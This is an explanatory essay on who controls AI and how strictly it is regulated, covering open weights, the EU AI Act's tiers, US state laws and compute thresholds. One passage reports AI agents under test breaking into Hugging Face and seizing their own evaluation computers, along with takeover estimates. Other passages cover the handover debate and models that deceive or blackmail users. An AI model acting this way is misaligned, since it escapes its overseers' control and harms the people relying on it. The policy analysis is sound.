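# Who should control AI and how strictly it should be regulated

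## What does it mean to control an AI system, and what does it mean to regulate one?

AI governance is the body of laws, company policies and international agreements that determine who may build and use AI, and on what conditions. Most of the current debate concerns general-purpose AI, which the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks in different contexts. The same system may draft a contract, write software and answer a medical question.

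People who argue about governing AI are often arguing about both control and strictness. Control is the practical power to decide who may build, run, change, use or shut down an AI system. Strictness is how much the law requires, from publishing a document to complying with an outright ban. People may object that a few companies decide everything, which is a complaint about control, or that those companies face no real rules, which is a complaint about strictness. Fixing one problem may leave the other in place. For example, a government can impose many obligations on a company that remains the only holder of the technology, or end that company's monopoly without placing any requirements on its new competitors.

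### From chips to users

No one has complete control over an AI model. Several parties between the chip factory and the user can block it, and the simplest way to identify them is to follow one model from start to finish.

A company that wants to train a new language model first needs chips. The most capable models require tens of thousands of specialised processors or more, running for weeks or months. Nvidia, an American firm, designs most of these chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Either could decline the order. The United States government can also block a sale. In October 2022, it began requiring a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China. Refusing to supply chips can stop a model from being trained, but a supplier can hardly tell whether the buyer will use the model to design drugs or malware, and it has little control over chips it has already shipped.

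Many developers rent computing power from a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft instead of buying it. The provider can turn a customer away or close the account halfway through a training run. Google trains its own models in its own data centres, so no outside cloud provider can deny it computing power in this way.

The developer controls training. The model starts as a very large set of random numbers. A training program has it predict the next fragment of a text, measures the error, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the error smaller, then repeats this over trillions of fragments. In later rounds, people or other programs grade the model's answers, which shapes how it behaves and which requests it refuses. The developer chooses the data, sets the grading, and decides when to stop. Engineers measure the computation used in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations, and some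 laws use the total to determine which models they cover.

Training produces a file of weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Whoever holds a copy can run the model and alter it. Copying the file also costs very little compared with training. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Who gets the file is therefore probably the most consequential decision in the whole process. The developer can keep the file to itself, and can also withhold the finished model from everyone. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites an Axios report based on more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers. They said that employees had begun to ask whether the companies could safely release some of their internal models at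 all.

An AI model can answer questions only when its weights are loaded into the memory of a working computer, and whoever runs that computer is the host. A host can keep records, filter requests and switch the model off. Developers host their own models or license a cloud provider to do it, and in either case they can set terms of access and close accounts. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons, according to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026). A developer that gives its weights away can't cut off users by closing accounts, because they can run the model themselves.

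The last party to control an AI model is the deployer, the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital, a bank or an employer sorting job applications. The deployer can leave the final decision to a member of staff, limit the system to minor tasks, or decide not to use it.

The state can intervene at any stage, but only through people or companies it can find and compel, and a handful of chip designers are easier to find than millions of users. States also depend on the firms they might have to compel. Sharma and Monalisa, in a column for the Indian Express, describe governments that claim to remain sovereign while they see, classify and sometimes coerce people through infrastructure that private companies built outside democratic accountability. Their example is Palantir, which sells software for defence, intelligence, immigration and policing. If they are right, a government may have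 less practical power to refuse than the law gives it, and control here means practical power.

### Open-weight and closed models

A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private, so that others can use it only through the developer's service or a cloud company that hosts the model under contract. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Its developer may still keep the training data and code private, which is why many people avoid calling such models open source.

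The company that develops a closed model controls its weights, hosting and access. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can host it and, with modest skill, retrain it to answer requests that it used to refuse. The developer can attach legal terms to the download, as Meta did in 2023 when it required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission before using Llama 2. Meta can sue companies that break these terms, but it cannot switch off their copies. Developers also cannot recall a file that others have already saved, which is the source of much of the dispute over open weights.

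A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day, whether or not it publishes their weights.

### The ladder of strictness

Laws on AI differ in subject and reach, but most of their demands can be ranked by how much freedom they leave the developer. For example, a developer might be about to release a model that is good at finding software flaws, a skill equally useful for repairing programs and for breaking into them.

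The lightest legal requirement is disclosure. The developer must publish what the model can do and how it tested the model, but may then release it whatever the tests found. An audit requirement adds an outsider who checks those statements against the model or the company's records. Under either rule, the developer still decides what counts as safe enough. Under a binding standard, the developer no longer makes that decision. For example, the standard might require a model to refuse nearly all requests for working attack code in a set test, and a developer that released a model below the required score would break the law.

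A licence requires a developer to wait for an authority's approval, whereas a standard lets it proceed until the authority catches a breach. Under a licence, a slow or undecided regulator therefore has the same effect as a hostile one. A stop order halts a particular system or company, often after something has gone wrong. Italy's data protection authority issued one against ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI blocked Italian users until late April, when it had made changes that the authority had asked for. A ban applies to everyone and provides no way to get permission.

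The ranking is rough because real statutes mix these demands, and a licence that officials grant to every applicant probably constrains less than a standard backed by inspectors and heavy fines. Legislators also have to choose among them without knowing how large the danger is. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", because acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

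Voluntary promises fall below the ladder because a company can withdraw them, yet they account for most of what developers do about risk. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. In these documents, developers describe how they plan to manage risk as their models improve. Bengio and colleagues add that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of these practices into legal requirements. Voluntary promises can still be demanding. *Making AI safer is not impossible* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, committed his company to independent safety auditors who would monitor its conduct. This amounts to an audit, but OpenAI could end the arrangement because no statute requires it.

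### Four combinations

Control and strictness can each be high or low without fixing the other, and real systems fill all four combinations.

| | Light rules | Strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| Few controllers | GPT-4 in the United States, March 2023. OpenAI kept the weights, and no federal AI law required a test, a report or a permit before release. | IDx-DR in the United States, April 2018. One company owned this software, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, and could not market it until the Food and Drug Administration authorised it. |
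| Many controllers | Mistral 7B in France, September 2023. The start-up Mistral posted the weights for anyone to download, before the European Union had passed its AI law. | DeepSeek-R1 in China, January 2025. Anyone may download the weights, but a company that offers the public a chatbot built on them falls under rules of 2023 on security assessment and registration, which work in practice much like a licence. |

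Each of the two American systems was under a single company's control. The law regulated the narrow program that examines eyes far more strictly than the general model that could discuss almost anything, because American regulators already licensed medical devices and had no equivalent for language models.

China's rules, however, apply only to services offered to the public, so they do not cover a person who runs DeepSeek-R1 on a private computer. Strict rules for many controllers may often work this way, applying to those who operate openly and missing the rest. All four combinations exist, but that does not prove they are equally stable. Compliance costs could drive small developers out, and free copying could leave a regulator with nobody to serve an order on, though these causal claims need separate evidence.

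### Control by which people, or by people at all

So far, "control" has meant control by some people rather than others. Whether people will control AI systems at all is a separate question.

People could lose control of AI without anyone choosing it. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Christiano is a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but speaks here only for himself. He bases his estimate partly on an incident in July 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the start-up Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, and took over the computers running their own evaluation. He thinks the incident unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would, except that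 the agents did not come to see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over fully. Bengio and colleagues were more reserved in February. According to The Korea Times, they found that current systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but at levels too low to enable a loss of control, and they considered the risk unusually ambiguous. Their judgment predates the July incident, and Christiano's figure is one expert's estimate, so it remains uncertain how close the danger is.

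People might also give up control on purpose, and in late 2026 the industry quarrelled in public over "handoverism", planning to let AI systems take over decisions. Scott Alexander, in *Against Against Handover*, finds the idea plausible and distinguishes it from successionism, the belief that AIs should take over whatever happens to human interests. He argues that a state is a service provider, and that people should be willing to automate the service if AI systems aligned with human interests could govern better. He also argues that a would-be tyrant today needs workers and soldiers, who may refuse, but that if machines replace both, whoever commands the machines can seize power unless they are loyal to democracy and to no commander. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, objects that it is hard to see what democracy would mean under such a regime, or where most of humanity would have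 consented to it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks much of the industry has accepted the outcome because it seems inevitable, without agreeing that it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees expect a handover and in many cases favour one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected governance by AI outright and said his view was mixed only on automating particular tasks, such as driving. Altman, as Castro notes, had already called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", so the two men may differ less than the headlines suggest. Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi and also opposes handover, replies that rejecting it is not a plan,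 and that the only alternative he knows of that is no worse is not building superintelligent AI.

People can hand control to AI systems informally. In *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions, a distinction that *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* restates. People hand over trust when AI systems could harm them and they rely on the systems not to. They hand over decisions when the systems decide by themselves in practice, even if not officially. A commenter on the post raises the difficult case of a president who makes every decision personally, but on the basis of briefings written by an AI system. A rule requiring a human signature would treat that president as fully in charge.

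How many people share control of AI is a separate question from how much control they actually have. One company might command perfectly obedient machines, in which case people would control AI but almost nobody would have a say in it. Or millions of people might each run AI agents without supervising them. Laws apply to people and companies, so they can regulate AI systems only indirectly, for instance by requiring developers to supervise what they build.

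### Which should the law settle first?

Legislators can start by deciding who controls AI, or by setting duties that bind whoever controls it.

Those who would start with control argue that duties depend on the people who carry them out. Sharma and Monalisa ask who can require a pause, and why that decision should rest mainly with the firms that stand to gain from moving first. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, asks whether a few dominant companies in Silicon Valley should define safety standards for the world. On this view, a legislature that writes duties without changing who has control may find that the regulated firms know far more than the regulator and end up shaping the rules.

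Someone who would settle the duties on AI before deciding who controls it can answer that a patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis is no better off because the software came from a small firm or a public agency. Duties also still apply when a system changes hands, and a parliament can impose them without first settling who should own the technology, which may take decades. But a duty has to fall on someone who can carry it out. Italy's order against ChatGPT worked within days because one company could block access. The same order against Mistral 7B would have had to reach everyone with a copy, since anyone can download the model's weights.

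The September 2026 argument over slowing down, which Hindustan Times also covers, was partly about whether the government had to act first. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that laboratories wanting to slow down could simply do so, and that their pleas for government intervention were requests for protection from competitors. Amodei argued that they needed at least a waiver from competition law, because an agreement among rivals to slow down could count as collusion. Competition law exists partly to stop a few firms from acting as one. A waiver would let the leading developers agree on restraint, but it would also let them coordinate over a technology that few others can build. Without a waiver, each has a reason to keep going as long as the others do.

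## How much oversight do different uses of AI need?

A legislature can regulate how people use AI without deciding who should own it. Under use-based rules, the duties depend on the task an AI system performs, such as ranking job applicants or reading an X-ray, and a task that can do little harm carries few duties or none. The largest example is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The EU amended it in July 2026, before its main duties had taken effect.

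The Act puts most of its duties on providers and deployers. A provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and offers it under its own name. A bank that builds and uses its own credit-scoring system is both a provider and a deployer. Someone who uses AI for purely private purposes is neither, and has no duties under the Act.

### The tiers of the EU AI Act

| Tier | Examples | Provider's duties | Deployer's duties | Start |
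|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring; inferring emotions at work or school; building face databases by scraping the internet | Not to sell the system | Not to use it | February 2025 |
| High-risk | Hiring, exam grading, credit scoring, border control, medical devices | Reduce risks, test, document and certify the system before sale; monitor it afterwards | Follow the instructions, assign a competent supervisor, keep logs | December 2027 or August 2028 |
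| Transparency only | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with a machine; mark generated content | Label deepfakes | August 2026 |
| Unregulated | Spam filters, most video games | None specific to the use | None specific to the use | None |

The fine for a prohibited practice can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €700 million. Small and medium-sized firms face the lower of the two figures, so a firm with a turnover of €20 million can be fined at most €1.4 million. Breaches of the high-risk and transparency duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

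A system can be high-risk because it serves a sensitive purpose listed in an annex to the Act, which covers areas such as employment, education, policing and migration. It can also be high-risk because it is part of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that already needs an outside safety check under European law. A provider can claim an exemption for a listed purpose if its system only does something narrow and procedural, such as converting CVs to a common format, but never if the system profiles people. The law firm Cooley reports that the European Commission proposed in 2025 to stop registering such exemptions in a public database, and that the Parliament and the member states rejected the proposal.

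*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the European Union's high-risk duties. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products. Legislators explained in the preamble that the technical standards showing companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities meant to supervise them.

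The delay may have effects that last well beyond the new start date. The duties won't apply to a system already on the market when they start unless its design later changes significantly, and new copies of the same model count as already on the market. A vendor that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it unchanged for years, and would have a reason not to improve it. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030.

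The Omnibus also made the Act stricter in one respect. From 2 December 2026, the Act bans AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies even to a provider that intended neither, if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images without significant technical changes and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The rule on this one use therefore also regulates how companies build image generators in general.

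### One model in four jobs

Under the EU AI Act, a developer that offers a general-purpose model to businesses across Europe has some duties regardless of what its customers do with the model. Other requirements depend on how each customer uses it.

An advertising agency asks the model for a shampoo slogan. The developer must ensure that generated text and images carry a mark that software can detect, though a service launched before August 2026 has until 2 December that year to comply. The agency has almost no duties regarding the slogan, beyond every deployer's general duty to support its staff in learning about AI. If the agency generates a realistic video of a real actor praising the shampoo, it must disclose that the video is artificial. The ordinary law against misleading advertising applies to both the slogan and the video.

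A software firm then uses the same model to build a product that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. Recruitment is on the Act's list, so the firm is now the provider of a high-risk system. Before selling it, the firm must work out how the product could harm applicants and reduce those risks, examine its data for bias, test its accuracy, and design it so that a person can overrule it. It must also write technical documentation and build in automatic logs. The firm certifies its own compliance, because the Act doesn't require outside inspection of hiring tools. The employer that buys the product must assign a competent person to supervise it, tell workers and applicants about it, and keep the logs for at least six months. A rejected applicant can ask what part the system played in the decision. Until these rules apply in December 2027, applicants must rely on discrimination law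 and on European data protection law, which since 2018 has given people a qualified right not to be subject to important decisions made by machines alone.

The employer might save money by pasting the applications into the developer's ordinary chatbot. This gives a general system a high-risk purpose, so the employer probably becomes the provider and takes on all the software firm's duties. Under the amended Act, the developer must then supply documentation, a list of known failures and technical access for testing, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Such a sentence in the terms of service may therefore leave the employer with the most duties, even though it knows the least about the model.

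A third company adapts the model to help hospitals diagnose disease. Software sold for diagnosis is a medical device, and most of it needs a certificate from a notified body, an inspection organisation approved by a national authority. The AI Act will add requirements in August 2028, and the same inspectors will check both sets. The European Union has told the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where product law already protects people well enough that parts of the AI Act need not apply. The hospital must follow the instructions, have trained staff supervise the system and report serious incidents. Diagnosis is the only one of the four uses in which an outsider normally has to approve the product before sale. That requirement is older than the AI Act and depends on what the company sells the software for. If a doctor types symptoms into a general chatbot that nobody sold as a medical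 device, the doctor's duty of care is the patient's main protection.

Finally, a police force wants the model to score residents by how likely they are to commit a crime. The Act has banned such scores since February 2025 if they rest solely on profiling or personality traits. If the system supports an officer's judgement that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime, the use is legal but high-risk. The force must then assess the effects on people's rights before using the system, and register it in a non-public part of the EU database. Because the ban covers only scores based "solely" on profiling or personality traits, a force might add an old arrest record to a profile and argue that the ban no longer applies.

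### Police and armed forces

The Act lets police use live facial recognition in public places only to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent a threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious crimes. National law has to allow it, and a court or independent authority has to approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours.

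National authorities still mostly supervise police use of AI. The Omnibus gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, exclusive power over many systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, but not over systems that police or border forces provide themselves. National authorities supervise those systems, as well as the forces that buy systems from others. For policing, the Act gives this job to data protection authorities or similarly independent bodies. They may be unable to fine police forces, because each member state decides how far regulators can fine public bodies.

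The EU AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private contractor builds them. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states. If an army lends such a system to the police, the Act applies to how the police use it. Otherwise, oversight falls to defence ministries, parliamentary committees and national courts. States that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review whether new weapons are lawful, but each state reviews its own, usually in private. The United States has not joined and relies on its own rules, including a 2023 Defense Department directive that requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons. The department can rewrite that directive. Suppliers may try to impose limits by contract, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

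Governments defend the exemption on grounds of secrecy and command. But if oversight should depend on the possible harm, it is hard to explain why a hiring tool should have more outside supervision than a system that selects targets.

### Why regulate the use?

The main argument for varying oversight by use is that the same error does more harm in some uses than in others. A model that invents a fact in one answer out of fifty is a nuisance to an advertising agency, which can discard the bad slogans. The same error rate could lead an employer to wrongly reject an applicant or a doctor to miss a tumour. A single accuracy standard would therefore be needlessly strict for advertising or too lax for medicine. Medical and banking regulators also know their fields, so they are better placed than a general AI agency to judge which errors matter.

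Supporters add that use-based rules leave developers free to experiment. A laboratory can train a new kind of model without asking permission, and the rules apply once someone uses the model for a sensitive task.

These rules also don't depend on who controls the technology. A bank that downloads an open-weight model to score borrowers has at least the same duties as one that rents access to a closed model. But the rules do little about users the regulator can't find. A fraudster who clones voices at home will ignore a requirement to write an impact assessment, and only criminal law is much use against him.

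### Narrow statutes and broad ones

Existing law can deal with some of these harms without an AI statute. In 2023, the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle an age discrimination case brought by the American employment regulator. The regulator accused it of programming its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. Such cases are harder when the system learned the rule from data, because the regulator then has to argue from unequal results. Protection under general law can also depend heavily on who runs the agency. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal results.

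Other legislators have restricted the use of AI in a single kind of decision. California's 2026 ban on AI-only firing decisions lets employers choose their models and doesn't depend on a general definition of high-risk uses. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill on automated decisions at work. The weakness of any such ban is that the human review can be cursory. A manager who approves forty recommended dismissals in an hour arguably complies with it.

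*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a much wider bill in Texas, HB 1709, which was under active consideration until mid-March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and users of AI to write risk management plans and impact assessments for any system whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to a job or to services such as banking and education. Proposals with the same framework had appeared in at least a dozen states.

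Ball and Ramakrishnan object that the bill's definition of a decision included the small steps leading up to a final decision. An employer might have needed an impact assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. They expect costs like these to deter some businesses from using AI and lead others to leave every choice about it to senior managers, although general-purpose technologies tend to spread through experiments by lower-level employees. They argue that rules for uses of AI can burden the economy more than rules for models, because many more people use AI than build it.

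Their example is a small business, but by their own description HB 1709 exempted users that the federal government classes as small. The result they consider absurd in Texas is deliberate in Europe, where the AI Act lists targeted job advertising as high-risk. An algorithm that shows a vacancy only to young men has discriminated before anyone applies. Perhaps HB 1709 went wrong by requiring the same paperwork for that algorithm as for one that makes the final decision to reject a candidate. In June 2025, Texas passed a narrower law aimed mainly at systems built or used with intent to harm or discriminate.

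Colorado did pass a broad statute. Its 2024 act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment caused by an AI system. Many in the technology industry warned that companies would avoid doing business in the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Legislators postponed the act, then replaced it on 14 May 2026, weeks before its new start date of 30 June. It will therefore never take effect, as Morrison Foerster (2026) point out. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and a sponsor of the replacement, called the original "pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

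Colorado's new law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about consumers. It drops the duty to prevent discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains, and relies on notices, records and, in some cases, a right to have a person reconsider the decision. The state has moved most of the way back from a binding standard to disclosure. EPIC, an American privacy group, complains that many of the industries likely to use such tools are exempt and that only the attorney general can enforce the law. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

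HB 1709 and Colorado's first act never applied to anyone, and Europe's high-risk duties haven't yet. Estimates of what such rules cost and claims about the people they would protect are therefore forecasts. A smaller New York City law offers some evidence. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers there and found that 18 had posted one. The city lets employers decide whether the law covers their tool, so the low figure could reflect evasion or a narrow definition. The law probably had little cost or effect for most of those employers.

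The worry about small deployers is still reasonable, since a shop that buys a hiring tool can't explain how its model works. The best remedy is probably to put the technical duties on the provider, which can do the work once for all its customers. The AI Act mostly does this, and the Omnibus lets smaller companies file simplified documentation. Putting the duties on providers doesn't help the employer with the chatbot, who becomes a provider without knowing it.

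### Who decides what counts as high-risk?

Risk usually means the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, argues that the AI Act's tiers are not based on any such calculation. For new systems, often nobody knows the probability, and whether one harm is worse than another is a question of values. The people who sort systems into tiers therefore rely on their own sense of what matters, and may overlook harms that mostly affect people with less power. Fry's examples include speech recognition that fails for some accents, and searches for "unprofessional hairstyles" that returned mainly pictures of Black women. She thinks such results can affect the course of people's lives, yet a regulator could easily class the systems that produce them as minimal risk.

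Fry is right that the list is a set of political judgements, and officials shouldn't present it as a measurement. But any law that regulates some uses more strictly than others needs such a list, and this one includes hiring, education and credit, where discrimination harms people most. If the prejudice about hairstyles turned up in a hiring tool, the provider would have to look for it and correct it.

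The new ban on intimate images supports part of Fry's case. The 2024 text had no such ban, and legislators added it after "nudification" apps had spread and harmed people, mostly women. They could correct the list, but only after the harm had occurred. Fry would keep the tiers but combine them with other kinds of regulation and revise them as results come in. She accepts that there was little evidence to go on when she wrote.

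### Dangers that arise before any use

Some dangers of the most capable models may appear before there is a use to classify. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a model could learn to deceive people during training, and that its users would have little chance of detecting this. They add that a rule for users makes particularly little sense if the danger is that the system will blackmail or defraud those users.

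Rules based on how AI is used can miss risks that arise before a system is sold. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 happened while OpenAI was testing its agents, so there was no hospital or employer using them that such rules could hold responsible. The AI Act's tiers would have helped little, because the Act exempts most research and testing done before a system goes on the market. Someone could also steal a model's weights from a developer that has not yet sold anything.

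Defenders of use-based rules can reply that an applicant rejected by a biased system needs protection regardless of what happens in a laboratory. This is a good reason to have such rules, but it does not show that they are enough. The EU evidently thought they were not, since it added separate duties for general-purpose models. Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the largest developers as companies.

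## Should rules for the most capable AI attach to the model or to the company?

A law that regulates the developers of the most capable AI has to specify which developers it covers. Legislators have usually done this by measuring the model, mainly by the amount of computation used to train it. Under the EU AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Act uses that term for wide-reaching dangers specific to the most advanced models. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. A law could instead use a measure of the company, such as its revenue or its spending on AI research.

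### Why legislators count computation

Legislators worry about what a model can do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, but they need to know whom the law covers before anyone has tested the model for such abilities. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training computation an "imperfect proxy" for a model's abilities but use it as the most suitable measure for now.

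The proxy depends on a pattern that Caputo (2025) describes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. During pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, its errors fall at a predictable rate as developers add computation and data. Models that make fewer errors are also usually better at practical tasks such as programming, so a regulator who knows the size of a training run can roughly guess how capable the model will be. Large runs also need scarce chips and a great deal of money, so a rule based on computation applies only to a few rich companies.

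Computation also has practical advantages as a threshold. After Governor Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he asked a group of academics for advice on regulating advanced models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) evaluates thresholds by how early the number can be known, how easily people can agree on how to measure it, and whether an outsider can check it. A developer can use fairly authoritative methods to estimate its computation before training starts, and data centre operators may be able to confirm the result. The number of users, by contrast, becomes known only after release, which is too late to impose duties on how the developer chose its training data.

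### How to estimate training computation

Engineers often use a simple formula, in which parameters are the model's weights and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the program performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more per parameter.

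A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This is above the European threshold and below the American threshold of 10^26. To reach the American threshold, the developer would have to train the same model on about 83 trillion tokens or make the model larger. The formula also matches a Commission example reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, in which a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

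For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only the parameters used. DeepSeek's V3, on which the Chinese company built its reasoning model R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. The extra training that produced R1 probably didn't raise the total to that threshold, yet Bommasani and colleagues list R1 among the most capable models of March 2025.

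The European Union has a partial remedy for such cases, because the Commission can designate a model as posing a systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold. The Commission can consider test results, the size of the dataset, or whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users, and a scientific panel can alert it to models that the threshold misses. Caputo doubts that this flexibility will matter much. The AI Office has limited staff, and he expects officials to rely on the threshold because it gives them a definite answer.

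Any fixed compute threshold also covers more models as training runs grow. According to Epoch AI counts cited by Sexton (2026) in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, at least 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, but only a handful were thought to have passed 10^26. Projections for 2030 are 357 models above 10^25 and 239 above 10^26. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise the European threshold to ease the burden on local firms. The Commission can change the threshold without a new act of the European Parliament, but in April 2026 it still hadn't committed to doing so, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

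### SB 1047 and the small reasoning model

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example of a model-based rule is SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill would have covered a model if it was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million, or if it was made by fine-tuning (further training) such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Its developer would have had to write a safety plan and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

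Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws often use proxies, but they think the 10^26 FLOP threshold was a poor one. No research showed that models become dangerous at that level. Supporters picked it to cover the generation after GPT-4. Critics also pointed out that as computing gets cheaper, the threshold would eventually cover ordinary models. Legislators added the $100 million condition partly in response.

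In the month of the veto, OpenAI released early versions of o1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. It usually does better on mathematics and programming the longer it works. The extra work uses inference compute, the computation done when a model is used, which doesn't count towards a training threshold. Producing one token takes about two FLOP per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters uses about 10^14 FLOP on a 500-token answer. If it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning first, it uses about 21 times as much.

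OpenAI also released a much smaller version, o1-mini, which beat many larger models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. They cite a Microsoft research paper that put the model at about 100 billion parameters, though they warn that the figure could be wrong. If it is right and OpenAI trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 9 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of the American threshold. Within months, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both subjects. A developer can also run dozens of small models in parallel on parts of one task, and the group may be far more capable than one would expect from the training computation of any single model.

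These examples are good evidence that training computation can rank models in the wrong order of ability, but weaker evidence about how dangerous the models are. Coding skill matters for cyberattacks, but nobody has shown that o1-mini could have caused the kind of harm SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

### What counts as training?

Even a perfect proxy would need a rule for what to count, and Ball and Ramakrishnan list several hard cases. Developers often train a new model on text that an older model generated, so the rule would have to specify whether the computation used to generate that text counts toward the new model's total. It would also have to specify whether to count the work lost when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point. If models keep learning after release, every popular model might eventually cross the threshold. And if a regulated model invents a more efficient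 design, its developer could use it to train an equally capable successor that stays below the threshold.

Legislators have answered some of these questions differently. The preamble to the EU AI Act counts the computation used to generate artificial training data. SB 53, the law that California passed in 2025 after the veto, counts the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification, but its definition doesn't mention artificial data. Two jurisdictions with the same threshold could therefore classify the same model differently, which is the patchwork that Ball and Ramakrishnan feared. A company close to the threshold would also have a reason to choose whatever accounting keeps it below, and regulators might then have to audit training records without making anyone safer.

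Legislators could regulate dangerous abilities directly instead of counting computation. Sexton favours this and would give the authority to the federal government, which already has a centre that tests models. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that experts still disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them. They also fear that a developer would avoid testing its models if a bad result brought it under the law. This seems the most serious problem with an ability test, at least if developers run it. It matters less if officials can test models and designate them, as in Europe, though they can usually test only the models they know about.

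### What if larger training runs stop helping?

In early 2025, Caputo asked what would happen to these laws if pretraining stopped driving progress. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had reportedly been disappointed by their latest large training runs, and some researchers blamed a shortage of good text. Leading models seemed to train on about 15 trillion tokens, while one estimate put the world's total stock at around 300 trillion.

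He calls the highest level that developers can reach through pretraining alone the "pretraining frontier". If the leaders got stuck there, others could catch up. The leaders would need fewer of the scarcest chips, so prices would fall, and some of their researchers might leave to found competitors. Regulators would then have many more companies to watch and could no longer use computation to tell which were about to make a breakthrough. American controls on chip exports would lose much of their effect for the same reason.

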